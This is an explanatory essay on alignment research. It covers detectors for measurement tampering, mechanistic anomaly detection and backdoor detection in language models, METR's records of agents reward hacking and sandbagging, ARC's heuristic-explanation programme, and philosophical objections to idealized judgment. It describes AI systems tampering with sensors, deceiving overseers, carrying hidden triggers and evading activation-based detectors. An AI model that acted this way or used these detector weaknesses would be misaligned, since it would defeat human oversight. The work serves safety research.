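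Even the good scores on the vault programs call for some caution. The scores barely changed when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, which they take as a hint that the models relied mostly on patterns that have little to do with knowing Python. A simpler version of exclusion fine-tuning, which only leaves the untrusted positives out of training the overall verdict, scored 0.90, slightly more than the full method. The researchers therefore doubt their own explanation of why the full method works.

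The test also left out a difficult kind of case, in which the diamond is safe but a check would have passed even if the diamond were gone. In the burglary example, this would be a year when better locks prevented burglaries but someone doctored the survey anyway. Such cases made up half of the vault programs the researchers generated.

The results on the last two datasets may be weaker because the best technique treats disagreement between measurements as evidence of tampering, but a program with an ordinary bug can also pass some tests and fail others. Crime figures can likewise disagree when nobody has falsified anything. If insurers raise the cost of making a claim, for example, claims can fall while the survey stays level. The commissioner would need to remove such cases from her examples, or her probe would learn to detect changes in insurance costs instead of tampering.

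Other researchers seem to have made little use of these datasets, so it is hard to tell whether better techniques would close the gaps.

### What happens when a system trains against the detector

Besides measuring tampering, developers would want to lower the reward for suspicious results so that the system stops producing them. But all four datasets were fixed in advance, and nothing in them had adapted to avoid a detector.

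Training may also remove the evidence that the best technique needs. A system that gets no reward when its measurements disagree will learn to avoid disagreement, either by working honestly or by tampering with every measurement. The developers would then have many real positives, perhaps many fake ones, and few failed tampering attempts to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest having people stage partial tampering, or training a copy of the system to tamper somewhere safe. People should be able to tamper with some sensors even when fooling all of them at once is too hard.

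Even a working detector would help only with outcomes that someone can measure soon and in several ways. The researchers give the example of AI systems running a power plant. The owner could measure the plant's output thoroughly, and would mainly need to know that the AI systems weren't hacking the meters or secretly buying electricity from elsewhere. The researchers expect that the overseer would usually have to judge an action within about a week, so a detector would not help with ten-year forecasts.

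If an action could do great harm, finding out even a week later is too late. A model could instead predict the measurements before the action is taken, and the detector could check whether the prediction depends on tampering. None of the techniques in the study needs the real measurements to judge a new case. This approach would be much closer to ARC's original plan, but both the predictions and the detector would have to be reliable in rare cases.

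### Flagging the same answer for a different reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano introduced in 2022, builds on the second difference between honest success and tampering. Developers first use cases they trust to characterize how a model normally predicts that every sensor will look good. They then flag any new case in which the model reaches the same prediction in a different way, without having to understand either process.

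ARC has looked for a formal definition of "the same reason", but experiments have mostly used statistical substitutes. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a model's activations $x$ are from their average $\mu$ on trusted data, while allowing for how the activations usually vary together:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records those usual variations. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A case in which both equal 1 has a distance of about 1. If one equals 1 and the other −1, the distance is about 4.5, because the combination is unusual even though neither value is unusual alone.

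EleutherAI, an AI research group, tested this approach on the quirky models, which make systematic errors for Bob but not for Alice. It trained detectors on Alice's easy questions, then used them to distinguish her hard questions from Bob's. A simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95.

But a detector could get a perfect score in that setting from the name in the prompt alone. The researchers therefore replaced Alice and Bob with two groups of names and tested the detectors on names that were not used in training. Scores fell on several datasets. In EleutherAI's first report on the harder version, the best detector that scored one case at a time averaged 0.87. A later paper reports 0.82 for the same detector and 0.85 for the best competing one. When a detector could also use all the unlabelled test cases, the average rose to 0.94.

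EleutherAI also tried more mechanistic methods. One was attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if one part of the network behaved differently. The group hoped this would reveal an unusual route to an answer, but its *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the new methods consistently did better than detectors that used only activations.

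At least one success does not show up in the average. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, an attribution method scored 0.96, while its counterpart based on activations scored 0.51. The two kinds of method seem to detect somewhat different things. But simply combining them did not raise the average, and nobody would know in advance which to trust on a new task.

### A more capable model was harder to read

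EleutherAI had held back another model, Llama 3.1 8B, for a final check. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) gives results for it and for the older Mistral 7B. The table shows the average AUROC across detectors for six of the datasets on which both models had learned to answer differently for the two groups.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
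|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The detectors still worked on Llama's arithmetic, but elsewhere they did little better than guessing. On three other datasets, Llama had not properly learned Bob's errors, so there was no anomaly to detect. This does not explain the poor results on city populations and sentiment.

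Llama's activations for the two groups were closer together, which seems to be part of the explanation. EleutherAI found that this distance was a good predictor of how well a detector worked, but was only weakly related to how much the model's answers differed. A model can therefore behave quite differently for Bob without its activations looking very different, at least to these detectors. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

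Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all the models and tasks they tested. They think the methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests. They also ask whether anomalies become harder to detect as models train on more text. That would be a serious problem for overseeing advanced systems, though comparing two models isn't enough to establish a trend.

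### False alarms from harmless novelty

An anomaly detector flags whatever differs from its trusted cases, which can include honest work. Suppose all the commissioner's trusted cases involve police patrols. If better locks then reduce burglaries, a model might predict good figures for reasons absent from those cases. A detector that flags every unfamiliar reason will flag this real improvement as well as the forged survey.

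One of the quirky datasets shows this problem by accident. The right answer was "true" for more than 99% of its easy science questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Every hard question was unusual in a harmless way, so the detectors on Mistral averaged only 0.52. Such an imbalance doesn't always ruin a detector. The questions about city populations had a similar imbalance, and the detectors on Mistral still scored high on them.

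Roger and colleagues' best technique learns from conflicts between measurements on the untrusted cases. These conflicts provide some evidence of what tampering looks like, so the technique doesn't have to flag everything new as suspect. Pure anomaly detection doesn't use this evidence, but it can work with only one measurement, or none.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare cases in another way. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the model's loss on its answers. If two answers depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. For a new case $x$ and $n$ trusted cases, the basic score is

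$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}(\ell_i, \ell_x)$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_x$ are the lists of losses across all the changes. A low score means that the trusted cases can't explain the new answer.

The researchers tested this on models with backdoors, which behave abnormally when a hidden trigger appears in the input. With a simple trigger that a small language model had learned thoroughly, their method had an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.94 for the Mahalanobis distance. In a harder test, the trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. Their method scored 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for the best of the older detectors. Keenan and colleagues also cite work showing that detectors that rely on activations can be evaded.

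These results are much better than EleutherAI's, but a planted backdoor may be far easier to separate from normal behaviour than a bad habit that a model learned along with everything else. The method is also slower, and it needs cases in which people trust the reasoning as well as the answer. It would still raise alarms about inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. In a preliminary test on an image model, unfamiliar images formed their own groups, separate from both normal and backdoored images, which could help a person sort the alarms afterwards.

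### Tampering that nobody staged

All the experiments above use anomalies that researchers planted. Roger and colleagues wanted later researchers to train a system that has a reason to tamper and learns to do it, because such a system must understand its tampering well enough to carry it out.

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, released the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 records of AI agents from 21 models working on software and research problems. METR focused on reward hacking, in which a model games its task, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR told the models to misbehave in some runs, but in others they did so without being told to.

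METR found the unprompted cases by looking for abnormal scores, searching for keywords and reading the records. Researchers can now train detectors on unscripted misbehaviour, an improvement on programs about a vault. But all three methods could have missed an agent that got an ordinary-looking score and wrote nothing suspicious, so the collection probably contains too few of the cases that the commissioner most needs to catch.

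## The Alignment Research Center's search for mechanistic explanations

A detector can flag unusual activity inside an AI system without anyone knowing why the system acted as it did. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a computer program that can work out the reason from the network's weights. With such a program, the police commissioner could check for a forged survey without relying on her AI system's answers.

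### From asking to explaining

In its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for a way to train a model to answer questions honestly. Its later post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, keeps the report's example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras but changes the task. The new task is to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that someone will make it appear to stay. Developers need an explanation of why the model makes its prediction, but the model doesn't have to answer questions.

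ARC is looking for what it calls heuristic explanations, which are arguments that estimate a quantity without proving it. Mathematicians already use such arguments. Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If the primality of $n$ and of $n+2$ were independent, both would be prime for about 1 value of $n$ in 190. The actual figure is about 1 in 145, partly because $n$ and $n+2$ are always both odd or both even. Accounting for this and similar facts about division by 3, 5 and so on corrects the estimate, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

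An explanation of a neural network might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would take the explanation as input and use it in one of two ways.

The first is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means judging whether a model reached a prediction for its usual reason. Experiments have used statistical measures to do this, which an explanation would replace.

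The second is low-probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model will do something so rare that testing is unlikely to reveal it. Suppose the AI system forges the survey only when a scrambled code computed from its instructions equals one particular 64-bit number. Testers will almost certainly never find instructions that trigger the forgery. But developers can use a heuristic argument that assumes the code is random to estimate the chance of forgery at 1 in $2^{64}$. Because this estimate is above zero, they could train the system to reduce it without ever seeing a forgery.

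### The matching sampling principle

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes eliciting latent knowledge as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. By then ARC had adopted a more concrete goal, which it set out in *Competing with sampling*. It wanted to estimate a network's average behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as it could by running the network on random inputs.

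In ARC's example, a detector calls an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and they are independent, so the chance of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe only by running the system and counting catastrophes would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who understood that the conditions for a catastrophe were independent could estimate the probability of each one separately, using about 3 million samples in total.

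The estimate depends on the three conditions actually being independent. If they always occurred together, the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. The hard part is therefore learning how the conditions are related.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a suitable explanation can always make up for not sampling. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ is a context and $x$ is a random input. Averaging the outputs for $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The principle holds that every network design has an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and every set of weights has an explanation $\pi$ of roughly the network's size or less, such that

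$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\operatorname{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

The estimator must take no longer than sampling would, up to a constant factor. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could simply contain the answer. The context $c$ is random so that the explanation has to help with many questions about the same network.

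The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles the behaviour it has examined. Suppose a simple argument predicts an average output of 0, but 100 random inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. If there are $2^n$ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would keep the prediction of 0 for the unexamined ones and estimate $100/2^n$, until it had a structural reason to expect 1 elsewhere. This seems absurdly cautious for most purposes, but it makes more sense for a system that may behave well because it detects that it is being tested.

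ARC aims only to match sampling on networks in general because some may have no useful structure. If a method never does worse than sampling, ARC expects it to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. It wants to watch the training because most cryptographers believe that a program's code can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from it except the program's outputs. The same could be true of a finished network's weights.

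### Rare outputs in small transformers

The first test on language models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), came before the principle. Wu and Hilton fed random text of eight kinds, such as strings of Python code, to transformers with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular word or symbol would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. To measure these, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times, but they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

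One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output, then corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. The other group, closer to ARC's ideas, looked for patterns in the model's internal activity. Its main method split each recorded set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but assumed the parts were independent.

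Both groups of methods beat ordinary sampling, but searching for inputs usually worked best, which was disappointing for ARC's approach. Wu and Hilton remained interested in that approach because searching fails when nobody can find a triggering input, as with the scrambled code.

In the published comparison, the researchers also helped every method by using the true probabilities to adjust its estimates. They did this because many estimates were exactly zero, which their error measure could not handle. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a developer would not have those probabilities, and propose a measure that can score a zero without this adjustment.

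They also propose a new method that approaches the rare output in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target word, makes small changes to them and repeats. If a tenth survive each stage, nine stages give an estimate of $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, ARC's older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A commissioner worried about forgery might prefer overestimates, although too many false alarms would waste her investigators' time.

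### Random networks and a contest

ARC then turned to a simpler case, multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Each unit in these networks takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it. A common function outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. This formula gives the average without sampling, whereas an estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

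Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of calculation to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm tracks the averages of the units in each layer, how the units vary together, and more complicated statistics called higher-order cumulants. It uses these to calculate the same statistics for the next layer.

On networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order statistics did worse than sampling. The researchers proved that, for a fixed depth and certain simple unit functions, their method outperforms sampling once the network is wide enough.

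The method did particularly well on rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 ordinary samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. Ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because their guarantees cover only random networks, and the network stops being random as it learns.

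ARC is now asking other people to improve the method. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes over the later rounds. Contestants receive the weights of a random network and estimate its average outputs within a computing limit. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers, a depth at which ARC's own method had begun to perform poorly. ARC expects the best algorithms to avoid sampling, but contestants may use any method. The program that counts their computing is a proxy that someone could game, and ARC warned contestants not to hack it.

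By August, the networks were much deeper. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by a contestant under the name skibidi toilet (2026), describes an entry for networks of depth 32. Cubature estimates an average by evaluating a function at carefully chosen points. If an entry like this won, the contest would provide less support for ARC's idea that the best methods reason from a network's structure.

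### Matolcsi's critique

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt that its plan could work. In 2025 he published three posts about the plan's obstacles, and ARC recommended them to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

His main worry was about facts that a model learns from data but nothing inside it can explain. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. An explanation of the model has to include this pattern without explaining it. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" without explaining it, it won't reveal when a model behaves well only to avoid suspicion.

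At the time, ARC hoped that a good way of scoring explanations would direct a limited computing budget to the facts that matter. Matolcsi doubted that anyone knew how to build such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. A search for better explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's law of gravity and never reach the part of the model that produces a plan to deceive someone.

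He also worried about explanations that refer to goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. Similarly, one could explain a good picture of the diamond by saying that a competent AI system has the goal of making the cameras show one. This explanation holds whether the system protects the diamond or fools the cameras.

Matolcsi gave the full plan roughly a 0% chance of working and reported that his colleagues usually gave it 10% to 20%. One of those colleagues agreed that several of his objections were serious, and also worried that the estimator's error could obscure a very small estimated chance of catastrophe.

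ARC replied in 2026 that it no longer plans to divide a model's behaviour into parts that need explaining and parts that don't. It now expects to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. Only facts about the outside world would come from data, and ARC would look for the simplest ones that account for what the model learned. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough to be one of these facts, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would try to derive it from simpler facts.

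This is a good answer to the question of where to draw the line, and it removes the need to divide up a budget as Matolcsi described. But ARC acknowledges that it makes the task larger, and has not yet tested it on a network trained on real data. ARC had less to offer on systems that build or hire other agents. It said that an aligned AI system might still fail to align the systems it builds, and that ARC's methods would not guarantee success.

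### The programme in 2026

In 2026, after the contest had begun, ARC researcher Mike Winer described the state of the work. His *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists four things the plan needs and a fifth that is optional.

| What the plan needs | Winer's account of progress |
|---|---|
| Estimators that work from a network's weights | Good methods for random multilayer perceptrons |
| A way to find the structure that training adds | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
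| A way to handle real-world data | Very little concrete work, though the questions are clearer |
| A definition of the behaviour to train for | Very little recent work, and the most neglected part |
| Anomaly detection | Mostly on hold, with no precise mathematical conjecture |

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano announced his return to ARC as executive director in the second half of 2026. He describes ARC's plan to find mechanistic explanations as a backup in case current alignment methods stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he considers 20% to 30% likely. The plan depends on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he considers less likely than not.

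He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce a 20% risk of AI takeover to 19.6%, which he thinks is a lot for one small organization. He also thinks that if the plan fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

### The distance to a frontier model

The random networks with four hidden layers have about 330,000 weights. A model with a trillion weights would be about 3 million times larger, but the difference in size may be easier to overcome than the differences in structure and inputs. Nobody selected the random weights for what they do, so an estimator can safely treat many quantities as nearly independent. Training selects weights because their outputs look good, and a habit of forging surveys would be the kind of hidden structure that makes such an estimate wrong.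 ARC's tests also use much simpler inputs, random numbers drawn from a known distribution, whereas nobody can write down the distribution of requests that a city will send to its AI system.

Even a perfect estimator would measure only how often the commissioner's catastrophe detector would raise an alarm. If Policy C's forgery fooled the detector, the estimated risk could be close to zero even though the system forged the survey every year. ARC hopes to catch this kind of error largely by explaining why results look good, but its work on anomaly detection is mostly on hold.

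In 2025 ARC reported partial success with networks that have one very wide hidden layer and in which only the final layer of weights is trained. If ARC could use an explanation built during training to beat sampling on even a simple network with every layer trained, its plan would have its first direct support. Winer says that good toy examples would be a major advance and continued failure to produce them would be "a huge red flag".

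## Whether considered human judgment is the right target

Suppose researchers had solved every problem described so far. The police commissioner's AI system gives her the information it has, nobody has falsified the household survey, and she has as much time to think as she wants. The system proposes Policy F, which would put face-recognition cameras on every street. Nobody disputes that burglaries would fall from 10,000 a year to 5,000, or that the police would have a record of where every resident goes.

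Whether the city should adopt Policy F depends on how much privacy is worth, and more data on burglaries won't settle that. The fourth of the five tests is whether people ought to want a system that perfectly matches the commissioner's considered judgment on such questions. The agendas mostly take the answer for granted, but philosophers have argued about a similar idea for decades.

### What a person would want if she knew enough

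In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller named Lonnie who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want his actual self to drink clear liquids instead. Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed version of him, who made no errors of reasoning, would want his actual self to want. The informed version acts as an adviser to someone whose needs may differ from his own. For example, he wouldn't need a map of a city himself, but he would see that his lost counterpart does.

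David Lewis gave a related account of value in 1989. He held that people value something when they want to want it, so a smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes does not value smoking. On his account, something is a value if people would be disposed to value it once they had imagined it as fully as possible.

Both accounts allow people to be wrong about what is good without assuming that goodness exists independently of what anyone wants. This appealed to people thinking about AI. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) recommended theories of this kind for machine ethics. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* treats "What is right?" as a question about where a person's decision-making would lead with more knowledge, more self-control and more time to consider arguments. It excludes arguments that "hack" the person's brain, but a developer would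 need some way to tell which arguments those are.

### Four objections

J. David Velleman argued in 1988 that full information does not settle what someone would want, because the same facts can be presented to her in different ways. The commissioner could read that Policy F will prevent 5,000 burglaries, or watch an interview with a man who no longer sleeps after a break-in. Each might leave her with a different preference, and neither is the one correct way to present the facts vividly. The argument assumes that these differences would remain after she had seen every presentation. A defender of considered judgment can say that she should see them all, though she would still have to see them in some order, which might also affect her preference.

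David Sobel objected in 1994 that, to compare two ways of life, the informed adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one. But someone who has lived with modern conveniences can't experience an Amish life as a person who has never known anything else does. The adviser might forget each life before starting the next and then remember them all at once, but it isn't clear that one mind could hold and compare those memories. The objection matters only where a person must live a life to learn enough about it. That seems plausible for a choice of religion but less so for Policy F, since the commissioner can talk to burglary victims and to people who have lived under surveillance.

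Connie Rosati asked in 1995 why anyone should listen to a fully informed version of themselves. A person's character limits what she can appreciate, so a version of the commissioner who fully appreciated every possible life would have a very different character. This adviser's wishes might matter no more to the commissioner than a stranger's. The argument assumes that advice about a person's good has authority only if she has reason to accept the adviser's standpoint, which is contested. People do follow doctors who are nothing like them, but mostly on how to reach a goal they already have, such as health.

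David Enoch raised a more basic challenge in 2005. On these theories, a policy is good because a well-informed judge would want it, and Enoch asked why anyone should then prefer her informed wants to her actual ones. It makes sense to consult an accurate watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and it would make sense to consult a well-informed judge for the same reason if some policies were better than others whatever anyone thought. He suspected that philosophers idealize mainly to avoid embarrassing examples. His argument assumes that tracking an independent truth is the only good reason to idealize. Sobel later replied that information also helps people want things for what they really are. That reply covers Lonnie, who was wrong about milk, but not obviously the commissioner, who isn't wrong about the cameras.

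### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies the idea to all of humanity. It uses "volition" to mean what someone wants in a deeper sense than his stated choice. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is to have box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where the answers agree.

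He expected three kinds of trouble with the extrapolation. Spread means that a person's volition is unpredictable. Muddle means that it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now, who would find it incomprehensible if the distance were great.

These problems should weaken an instruction to do something much more than an instruction not to do something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He also thought a young AI should stop and call a programmer if the extrapolation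 became too chaotic. He had changed his mind about some of these rules before he released the essay, and he described the whole proposal as a starting procedure for finding out what procedure people would rather have.

He also considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. But Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, in part because of changes that most people now regard as progress. A present-day judge might likewise block a moral improvement as readily as a mistake.

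### A precise definition

Yudkowsky called his formula poetic, and nobody could have written it as a program. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define a goal of this kind exactly for an AI system. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process for finding the right goal instead of specifying the goal itself.

The definition first picks out one person's mind mathematically, using detailed data about her brain. It then describes an imaginary environment where she has a vast amount of time and an extremely powerful computer. She can use these to study, consult copies of herself or set up a whole society. Whatever she finally decides becomes the AI system's goal. No computer could run this process, so the system would have to estimate the result, much as a mathematician can reason about a number that nobody has calculated. HCH, the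 endless tree of people consulting each other, is another imagined process with a similar role.

Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not consider it an adequate way to control AI. Critics worried that such a strange environment might twist the person in unpredictable ways. A commenter argued that the person inside the definition can think about the AI system outside it, and may use her computer to predict what it will do. The system could then choose its behaviour so that she would settle on an easily achieved goal.

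Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, compares two ways of using such a process. Let $U(w)$ be how good he would judge a world $w$ to be after idealized reflection, and let $U'(a)$ be how good he would judge an action $a$ to be. An AI system could choose the action that maximizes either of these:

$$\mathbb{E}[U(w) \mid a] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[U'(a)]$$

The expression on the right is the rule that approval-directed agents follow. Under this rule, the imagined judge works out how actions should be connected to results, so developers don't have to. Christiano was unsure whether it could replace the expression on the left, because pursuing good worlds might be a useful way to organize a capable system. Both expressions depend equally on what "idealized reflection" means.

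### Which version of reflection?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had found this kind of view plausible, examined that question in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values. He imagines a version of himself with full information, who would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This "Galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe says that what the machines compute is a little like happiness but isn't conscious, and that he can't explain its appeal. The ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead. It is hard to say whether Galaxy Joe has seen something precious or lost his way, and on this theory there is no independent truth about value that could decide it.

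Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure for reflecting. One relies on facts alone and gives the person all the information there is. But with all that information, the commissioner would still have to decide how to weigh privacy against safety, and whether to trust her intuitions more than a simple principle.

A person could reflect in whatever way she favours now, but she may be torn about how to reflect, or she may favour a bad method. For example, some people would choose to lock in their present beliefs and never learn anything that threatened them.

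The remaining possibility is to use the method she would favour after reflecting. This is circular, and bad methods can pass the test. If a captor brainwashed her into wanting as many paperclips as possible, she would approve of the brainwashing because it led her to pursue paperclips.

Carlsmith concludes that a person's idealized selves are better treated as advisers than as an authority. He can listen to them, but he still has to choose which ones to trust and how far. He also grants that vagueness may not matter much in many cases. No version of himself that he can plausibly imagine wants to torture cats or spend its life eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do either.

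This conclusion is sensible for a person but awkward for someone training an AI system. Carlsmith can put off choosing advisers until he needs them. Developers who want a model to predict the commissioner's considered judgment need a definite answer for each training example, so they have to decide how long she thinks, who helps her and what she reads first. Where these decisions affect her answer, the developers have partly determined her judgment.

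### The same arguments in opposite orders

Suppose the commissioner rates Policy F on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (certainly) and starts at 50. She will hear two good arguments. The safety argument, which supports a rating of 90, is that people who live in fear of burglary aren't free either. The privacy argument, which supports a rating of 10, is that people behave differently once the police can see everywhere they go.

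She follows a simple, invented rule. If an argument's conclusion is within 50 points of her present view, she finds the argument convincing and moves three-quarters of the way towards its conclusion. If the conclusion is further away, she thinks the argument must contain a mistake and ignores it.

| | Safety argument first | Privacy argument first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 |
| After the first argument | 80 | 20 |
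| After the second argument | 80 | 20 |
| After hearing both many more times | About 90 | About 10 |

The second argument fails in both cases because it is now 70 points away. If she hears the safety argument first, she sees privacy as one comfort among others, and the privacy argument then seems exaggerated. If she hears the privacy argument first, she decides there are things the police must not know, and the number of burglaries then seems irrelevant. She ends with the same information either way. Hearing the arguments again would not change her view in either case, and she would defend it sincerely.

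A system that perfectly predicted her considered judgment would have two correct predictions to choose from. Averaging them gives 50, which neither version of her believes. The system could instead act only where both versions agree, as Yudkowsky suggested for disagreements between people. Both versions would surely reject Policy C, which falsifies the survey, but they would never agree about Policy F.

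Her views are also less stable than they look. Suppose she has settled at 10, and the system offers a milder argument for a rating of 50. She moves to 40, which puts her within range of the safety argument, and that argument moves her to 77.5. A system that knew how she reasons could lead her almost anywhere in small steps, without telling her anything false.

### Philosophers who were asked to reflect

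The order in which people consider moral puzzles can affect their judgments, and careful thought may not remove this effect. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that order affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, though philosophers ought to be good at careful thought about moral problems.

They then tried to eliminate the effect. For *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. One was Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop,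 in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

The researchers told half the participants to reflect, consider arguments on both sides, and think about how they would respond to other versions of the case. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and typically took about twice as long as the others.

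On average, people rated Switch at 3.2 when they saw it first and at 4.2 when they saw it after the other case. The order also affected whether they treated the two cases alike.

| Participants and cases | Same rating for both, Switch first | Same rating for both, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors who specialize in ethics | 26% | 56% |
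| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

Since the researchers randomized the order, the top row suggests that at least a fifth of those participants would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the opposite order. Reflection made people less likely to rate the two cases equally, but the researchers found no sign that it reduced the effect of order. They also found no sign that expertise, familiarity with the puzzles or a stable opinion beforehand reduced it. The ethics specialists seem to do worse than other philosophers, but that difference was not statistically significant.

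Wording mattered even more. In one problem, 800 people will die of a disease unless the government acts. It can save 200 of them for certain, or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many people would die, compared with 32% when equivalent options were worded in terms of how many would be saved. An AI adviser can likewise describe Policy B as preventing 2,000 burglaries or as allowing 8,000.

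These results show that telling experts to think carefully is not enough to make their judgments independent of how cases are presented. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, later research has confirmed the order effects. But participants who reflected typically spent only about 100 seconds on their first boxcar case, while the commissioner is supposed to have a week or more. With a week, a philosopher might notice that she had treated two similar cases differently and work out why. The result surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who still expected some level of expertise to protect people from such effects.

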